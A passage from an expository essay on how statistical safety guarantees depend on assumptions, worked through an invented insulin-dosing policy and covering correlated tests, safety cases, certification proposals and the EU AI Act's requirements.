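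Ord and colleagues reply that when P(X | A) is extremely low, almost any value of P(X | not A) will be higher, so doubt about A raises the overall probability of X. This is convincing when P(X | A) is one in a billion but less so when it is 5%, because some violations make the test stricter, and an unsafe policy might then pass less than 5% of the time. The company therefore needs to consider which way each assumption is likely to fail. The error makes the candidate look safer than it is if careful doctors gave the high dose mainly to robust patients, or if clinics with sicker patients are the most eager to adopt the policy.

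Finally, an assumption can be false but close enough to the truth to be useful. Greenland and Rafi (2019), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, write that the assumptions behind a study of human subjects are never all correct. If A meant that every assumption was exactly true, P(A) would be zero and the formula would be useless. Ord and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that a model be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false but adequate for many calculations.

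The insulin company can define "adequate" in numbers. Its upper bound was 4.7%, so the harm rate can rise by 0.3 percentage points before the conclusion fails. If the risk for children is 15 points higher than for adults, as in the test data, their share of patients can rise from 10% to 12%. The company therefore needs to assume only that at most 12% of patients will be children. This could easily be true, even though the share will almost certainly not be exactly 10%.

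### Second arguments

Doubt about one argument matters less if another argument supports the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues cite an assessment of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Physicists gave three arguments against this, all of which would have to fail for the danger to be real. They first argued that several theories predict such black holes would decay almost at once. They then argued that any that didn't decay would probably keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether there was a danger. Finally, they argued that even if the first two arguments failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

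If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But arguments about the same system often share an assumption. Suppose the insulin company adds a fresh audit to its original test, and both rely on the same type of glucose meter, which has a 3% chance of missing dangerous lows. If the meter accounts for 3 percentage points of each argument's 10%, and the other causes of failure are independent, both arguments fail 3.5% of the time. Further audits with the same meter can't bring the chance that every argument fails below 3%.

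Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model two arguments about software, one based on a long series of tests without a failure and the other on a formal check that the program meets its specification. In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Together they leave a 4.5% doubt, higher than the 1.4% given by multiplying the two doubts. The two arguments can fail together because a mistake in the specification can also lead testers to accept wrong results.

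A successful second argument can even lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful formal check reduced it to 96.7%. The model assumes that a program always passes a check against a wrong specification, so passing raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright say some of the values seem unrealistic, and they don't know whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce the effect. The gain from 12% to 4.5% is probably a better guide to what a second argument can achieve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also suggests that diverse sub-arguments might help, after finding high confidence very hard to reach with a single chain of claims.

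### Doubt about independent tests

So far the doubt has been a single number added at the end. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) instead build doubt about one assumption into the analysis, so that the test results can change how much doubt remains. They study software that must respond to occasional demands, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Assessors usually treat the test results as independent, but failures can cluster because one difficult situation produces many similar inputs, and successes can cluster if the test cases happen to be easy.

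They use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the probability that the software fails on any given demand, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the overall failure rate at x, the probability of a failure after a success must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability of n tests without a failure is therefore

L(x, λ; n) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

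If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of n clean tests is 1 − x, however large n is.

Suppose that before testing, an assessor gives a 90% probability to the software being good, with a failure rate of 0.0001 and independent tests, a 9% probability to it being bad, with a failure rate of 0.01 and independent tests, and a 1% probability to it being equally bad but with fully correlated failures. To update these beliefs, the assessor multiplies each probability by L and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

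| Tests without a failure | Good | Bad, independent | Bad, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 98.8% | under 0.001% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 97.1% | almost 0% | 2.9% |
| 50,000 | 38% | almost 0% | 62% |

The first thousand clean tests all but rule out bad software with independent failures, which would almost certainly have failed by then. Further clean tests are evidence against the good software. At a failure rate of 0.0001, it would fail about five times on average in 50,000 tests, and it has only a 0.7% chance of never failing. The correlated software has a 99% chance of a clean record of any length. A long clean record therefore favors the correlated software over the good software, and the assessor should start to suspect the test.

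If the model is taken literally, software with fully correlated failures would never fail again after its first success. Its failure rate of 0.01 matters only if deployment starts a new sequence, which may begin with a failure. This fits the explanations Salako and Zhao have in mind, such as unusually easy test cases or a checking program that fails to notice errors. In both cases, the clean record reflects the test conditions and may not continue once they change.

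### The least confidence the evidence allows

Assessors can rarely justify a complete set of starting probabilities. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a few statements of confidence, such as "75% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000". The method finds the starting belief that fits these statements and leaves the least confidence after testing.

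Salako and Zhao applied this to three imaginary assessors who, before any tests, were 60% to 83% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. Each also gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between test results and 5% to negative correlation. At first, the conservative confidence rose almost as fast as the confidence from an ordinary calculation that assumes independent tests. It then levelled off and fell towards zero, while the ordinary confidence approached certainty. Salako and Zhao prove that this fall eventually happens whenever the assessor gives any nonzero probability to positive correlation. Changing the probability of negative correlation made no noticeable difference.

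The fall to zero is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the curve doesn't follow any one person's beliefs. The method picks a new worst case for each number of tests. The speed of the fall also depends on what the assessor means by "good". In the three-way example, if the good software's failure rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.0001, which also allows much lower rates, belief in good software after 50,000 clean tests is 94% instead of 38%.

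In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao show that the fall disappears if the software may have no faults at all. Faultless software produces a clean record with certainty, so a long clean record no longer counts against it. If θ is the initial belief that the software is faultless, φ the belief in positive correlation and b the required limit on the failure rate, the conservative confidence rises towards

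θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ).

If "good" meant faultless in the three-way example, belief that the software is good would level off at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 98.9%, because clean tests can't distinguish faultless software from software whose failures are fully correlated.

One failure followed by a success rules out full correlation between tests, so an assessor may end up more confident after a nearly clean record than after a clean one, although each failure also greatly increases the number of tests required. If the assessor doesn't allow for the possibility that the system is perfect, small doubts about independence have large effects. In one of the companion paper's calculations, 100,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.0047% on the failure rate, with 99% confidence, if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor sees a 0.35% chance of positive correlation, the limit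 rises to 10%.

The companion paper argues that simple reactor software might be faultless but that a self-driving car's software can't be, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. An insulin policy with an expected harm rate of 2% can't be faultless either. If its 2,000 test days had included no harm, the company should have checked whether the glucose meters were recording low readings before trusting the result.

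The Klotz model keeps λ constant, so it can't represent a software update that adds a fault, or a season in which difficult demands are more common. Salako and Zhao recommend widening a model one step at a time and checking whether the conclusion changes. This is a sensible way to find out which doubts matter, but each wider model adds assumptions that could also be doubted, so the assessor eventually has to stop and make a judgement.

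### Four readings of a conditional guarantee

People can use the same proof to support quite different statements. The table shows four for the insulin policy.

| Reading | Statement | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| If-then statement | If the assumptions hold, an unsafe policy passes at most 5% of the time. | Only the proof |
| Degree of belief | An unsafe policy had at most a 14.5% chance of passing. | A probability that an assumption is false |
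| Worst case over a stated set | The 5% limit holds for any share of children between 5% and 20%. | The limits of the set |
| Contract | The company is liable for excess harm while the clinic keeps children at or below 20% of patients. | Someone able to keep each promise |

The if-then statement is true whenever the proof is correct, but it gives the clinic no reason to believe the "if". It is also hard to refute, because if the harm rate turns out to be 8%, the company can always answer that an assumption must have failed. Greenland and Rafi recommend replacing "If this study is valid then the drug must be effective" with "Either this study is invalid or else the drug must be effective". The two sentences are logically equivalent, but the second presents a failed assumption as a possible explanation for the result. For the insulin policy, the statement would become "Either the harm rate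 is below 5%, or the sample was unlucky, or an assumption is false". The clinic still can't tell from this which explanation is right, and Greenland and Rafi say the rewording isn't meant to settle that.

A degree of belief gives the clinic a number it can act on, but that number depends on the judgment of whoever supplied the doubt. Claiming a low risk this way can also require very high confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who believes, with a doubt of x, that the failure rate is below y. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next occasion is then x + y − xy, the formula that gave 14.5% above. To claim a 5% risk for a patient's next day, the company could show with 98% confidence that the harm rate is below 3%. To claim a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a belief that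 the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an expert would have to be 99.91% confident. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubt anyone could credibly express.

A guarantee can cover the worst case over a stated set, which avoids assigning probabilities to the assumptions. Shifty's intervals for group shares, the limit Λ on hidden confounding and the set of starting beliefs in conservative Bayesian inference all work this way. The guarantee still depends on the truth lying inside the set, which is more likely when the set is wider. Suppose the only doubt is about the share of children, and the company sees a 10% chance that it will exceed 12% but only a 2% chance that it will exceed 20%. A test that covers every share up to 20% lowers the total from 14.5% to 6.9%, but the company will reject some policies that would have been safe for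 the actual patients.

A contract names the person who must make sure that an assumption holds. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that we hold people responsible for considering the consequences of error and expect more care when those consequences are worse. A clinic's promise makes the assumption more likely to hold, because the clinic can count the children among its patients and return to the fallback policy when their share reaches 20%.

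Naming a responsible party is not enough if that party ignores the evidence. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers at its booster rocket supplier warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Under pressure from NASA officials, the supplier's managers overruled them, and the seven crew members died. Price points out that the institutions responsible for the decision existed and had the authority to assess the warning.

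Sometimes nobody is in a position to guarantee that an assumption holds. The clinic can't rule out hidden confounders in doctors' old records, and neither can the company unless it runs a randomised trial. A contract can still make the company pay for any resulting harm, which may persuade it to run the trial before release.

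## How certificates and safety cases can state their assumptions

A contract between the company and the clinic needs a document that sets out each promise and the reasons for believing it. Engineers already write something similar called a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that six British industries use them, and propose a version for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In their version, the developer must justify its assumptions about the deployment setting before it argues anything about the system's behaviour. One such assumption is that companies with permission to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. The case applies only for a stated period, and extending that period requires a new assessment.

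A statistical guarantee supports one claim in a safety case. For the insulin policy, the top claim could be "this dosing software is safe to use in these clinics". One supporting claim would be that harm stays below 5%, with the safety test as evidence. Other supporting claims would cover what the test doesn't address, for example that staff can switch back to the old dosing rule within an hour. The test's assumptions also become claims, and each needs its own evidence.

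### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for writing safety cases. A case is a tree of claims, with evidence supporting the lowest ones. Wherever the tree branches, the lower claims should together guarantee the one above. If they only make it plausible, the writer adds a *side claim* that closes the gap, such as "this list of hazards is complete", and has to find evidence for it. A writer who doesn't yet know what is missing can mark the gap with a side claim that reads "something missing here".

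A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of the argument. It may show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, or be evidence that the claim is false. The author has to search for defeaters, answer them and record the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a second team write a countercase, which argues that the claim is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby's worked case begins with a report of random tests, of the kind used for some nuclear systems. At first, the analyst concludes directly from the report that the probability of failure on demand is below some value, with a stated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby split this step in two. The analyst first records the fact that the system passed N tests, then infers reliability from that fact, with a side claim that the statistical model is valid and was applied correctly.

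Writing the fact down separately exposes a flaw, because an unreliable system will also pass N tests eventually if nobody counts the failures in between. The analyst therefore claims instead that the system handled N successive demands without a failure and had no other failures. A reviewer then asks whether the tests were sound, so the analyst adds side claims that the means of judging each output was reliable, that the procedure was sound, that the tested software is the software in use, and that nothing else could have spoiled the tests.

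In the insulin example, the fact should read "the only candidate tested on these records caused harm on 40 of 2,000 days". The shorter "a candidate caused harm on 40 of 2,000 days" would also be true if the company had tried twenty candidates and reported the best one.

Evidence should also help to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this compares the probability of the evidence e when the claim c is true with its probability when c is false:

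[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

A value near zero means the evidence is worthless. The policy passes the earlier check on 100 new patient-days about 98% of the time if the harm rate is still 2% and 44% of the time if it has tripled, so a pass scores (0.98 − 0.44)/(0.98 + 0.44) = 0.38. An average importance weight of 1 scores zero as evidence against a hidden confounder, because it is equally likely with or without one. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend exact figures here, and think rough judgements such as "low" or "high" already help.

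### Adding up the doubts

When a conclusion requires several claims to be true, subtracting the total doubt about them from 100% gives a lower limit on the probability that all of them are true, however the claims are related. If the claims are independent, multiplying the confidences gives that probability. For 20 claims held at 99% confidence each, the lower limit is 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 80%, and the product is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

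*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both methods to a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The main claim was that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three claims supported it, about detecting the attack, updating the safety case and shutting the system down. Each had a side claim, and a fourth side claim joined them together, making seven components. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave an overall confidence of 17%. Adding up the doubts gave no confidence, because they totaled more than 100%. An overall confidence of 95% would have required about 99.3% for every component.

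The study also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the starting probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 methods for quantifying confidence. All 12 gave implausible results when the reviewers slightly altered the inventors' own examples. Of 19 practitioners interviewed for another study, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure.

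Both methods also penalise thoroughness. If a company adds an assumption it had overlooked, the calculated confidence falls, although the system is no more dangerous. A company that lists nine assumptions at 99% confidence each gets 91%, while a competitor that lists only one gets 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound, and that their methods are conservative. They also accept that the absolute values mean little, and recommend using them for comparisons. That seems the right use, because a developer can compare the values to decide which doubt to investigate first, even if none of them is accurate. In the cyberattack example, answering one defeater would have raised the confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering another would have raised it only to 20%.

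### A certificate with a declared operating range

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate that regulators could require before release. It has two stages.

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, such as the amount of glare that a car's camera has to cope with. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects an accident rate that society tolerates.
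2. The developer tests the system within that range and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system receives the certificate only if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

(They write δ for the acceptable failure rate, which corresponds to the harm ceiling here and not to the failure allowance.)

The second stage needs only the system's outputs. The developer takes a random set of inputs that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each. For each copy, the developer records the highest score the system gives any wrong answer. The developer then fits a normal curve to each input's scores to get the probability of an error for that input, averages these probabilities and adds a Hoeffding margin. If the scores don't fit a normal curve, even after a standard transformation, the developer has to narrow the range or check every possible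 input.

The certificate doesn't apply to cases outside the declared range. A separate monitor has to detect these cases and trigger a fallback, such as a manoeuvre that brings the car to the lowest-risk state available. The system needs a new certificate if the operating conditions change or the developer makes a material change to it.

Safety outside the range therefore depends on the monitor, and Levy and Perl don't show how often one would fail. The robot experiments with BOKBO give reason for concern, because the robot less often refused to act once the noise exceeded its calibrated range. A monitor that checks only inputs would also miss a new insulin formulation.

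The test starts from inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so a braking system that overlooks 1% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still pass. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no test results for it. They point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion images. Even with an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, the developer would need 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

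The first stage is the more useful part of the proposal. If the authority publishes the limit and the range before the test, the developer can't adjust them to fit the result, and others can repeat the test.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires parts of such a statement for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI-based medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the 2026 amendments made no exception for these devices, despite requests from industry associations. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate December 2025 proposal to move the devices to another section of the Act's first annex.

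*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and that take account of the place and people involved. The provider must also formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and identify gaps in the data. *Article 9* requires testing before release against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but doesn't set a number. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the system's expected lifetime. *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

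Certificates also expire, under *Article 44* as it stood in May 2026, after at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and four years for other high-risk systems. The certifying body can suspend or withdraw one earlier. Five years is a long time for a guarantee that assumes a stable environment. In the earlier example, the harm rate rose from 1% to 3% during the test year. At that pace, it would reach the 5% ceiling one year after the test ended.

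Most of this is not yet in force. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards are also late, and only one of those planned for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management.

A company could follow these provisions without stating how large a violation its result can tolerate or who is responsible for monitoring each assumption. A clinic needs both details to know when to stop using the policy.

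### Two certificates for the same policy

The insulin company could issue a certificate with a single sentence:

> The dosing policy causes harm on fewer than 5% of patient-days, with 95% confidence.

A fuller version, again with invented details, could read as follows.

> Version 3 of the dosing policy causes dangerously low blood sugar on fewer than 5% of patient-days, if the conditions below hold. The test would pass an unsafe policy at most 5% of the time. It used one supervised day from each of 2,000 patients, 200 of them children. Blood sugar fell dangerously low on 40 of those days, 31 of them among the children.

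| Assumption | Evidence | Largest violation allowed | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient mix stays similar. | Clinics record every patient's age. | Children make up 15% of patients. | Clinic's medical director |
| Patients respond at home as they did in the trial. | Weak before release, because staff supervised the trial | Harm in each age group is one tenth above its rate in the trial. | Company's safety officer |
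| Glucose meters detect dangerous lows. | A more accurate sensor confirmed 97 of 100 readings on dangerous days, and the meters missed 3. | Meters miss 10% of dangerous days in each age group. | Company's device engineer |
| The test records were independent and unused. | One day per patient, and a register showing one candidate tested | None | Outside statistician |
| Clinics run the tested version. | Automatic check at installation | None | Clinic's IT manager |
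| Nobody tampers with the policy or its inputs. | A security test found no weakness, which doesn't rule one out. | None | Company's head of security |

The certificate expires 12 months after the test, or at once if the insulin formulation, the meters or the software changes. Dosing returns to the old rule if children exceed 15% of patients, more than 30 of the 1,000 patient-days audited each month are harmful, any condition marked "none" fails, or a monthly figure is missing.

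The three numerical limits share one margin, so the company has to set them together. With children at 15% of patients, the separate upper bounds for adults and children combine to about 4.0%. If the meters missed a tenth of dangerous days, the true figure could be 4.0%/0.9, or 4.4%. If harm in each group were also a tenth higher than in the trial, the figure could reach 4.9%. Allowing 20% children would have left no margin for faulty meters or a change in how patients respond.

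The evidence for an assumption can also be wrong. In the meter check, 3 misses in 100 give an upper bound of 7.6% on the miss rate, which is within the 10% limit, but that bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. Adding this to the test's 5% chance of being wrong leaves 90% confidence in the test and the meter check together, without accounting for the other assumptions.

Without the missing-figure rule, a clinic that stopped counting would never trigger the fallback. The old dosing rule also has to remain installed, and somebody needs to check that it is still safe.

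### Releasing the policy in stages

The weakest evidence in the table concerns home use, which the company can't observe before release. The company can limit the damage by releasing the policy to a small group first. Suppose the harm rate at home is 8%. Releasing the policy to 20,000 patients at once would lead to about 11,200 harmful days in the first week. Starting with 1,000 patients would lead to about 560, and an audit of one day per patient would find around 80 harmful days, far above the limit of 30.

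Results from the first stage support the second only if the early patients resemble the later ones. Clinics that volunteer to go first may have more staff or healthier patients, so the company should choose the first clinics at random where it can, and repeat the audit at each stage.

### Costs and unread conditions

The longer certificate takes more work to maintain. The monthly audits alone require 12,000 patient-days a year with a more accurate sensor. Some clinics will have to stop using a policy that works well for them, either because they treat many children or because of a false alarm. A policy with a steady harm rate of 2% would exceed 30 harmful days in about 1% of audits, so it has roughly a 14% chance of triggering the fallback within a year. A policy with a harm rate of 5% would pass a given audit only about 0.1% of the time. The company could allow an immediate second audit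 before switching back, but this would lengthen the delay when the policy is unsafe.

Suppliers that state their assumptions may also lose sales. A certificate that omits its conditions looks stronger than one that lists them, even when both depend on the same conditions, so a clinic comparing two suppliers might choose the one that disclosed less. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require the same format from every supplier.

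Busy staff may not read the longer version, and Article 13 requires instructions to be "concise" and "complete". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving executives a simple visual summary of the quality of the evidence and the argument, how much experts agree, and the overall confidence. It also recommends stating the risk itself, because people accept a treatment more readily when they hear that 90% of patients have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. The certificate should therefore refer to harm on up to 5% of days rather than safety on 95% of days.

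For the insulin policy, the summary could be "Harm on up to 5% of days. Not valid if more than 15% of patients are children. Expires 1 December 2027." This is short enough for a label, but it omits the meters and the weak evidence about home use, so it should appear only with the full table.

The company can also have the software enforce some conditions automatically. The dosing software could track patients' ages, refuse new patients when the share of children reaches 15%, check its own version and switch to the old rule on the expiry date. Staff would then have fewer conditions to remember, mainly those the software can't detect, such as a delivery of insulin with a new formulation.
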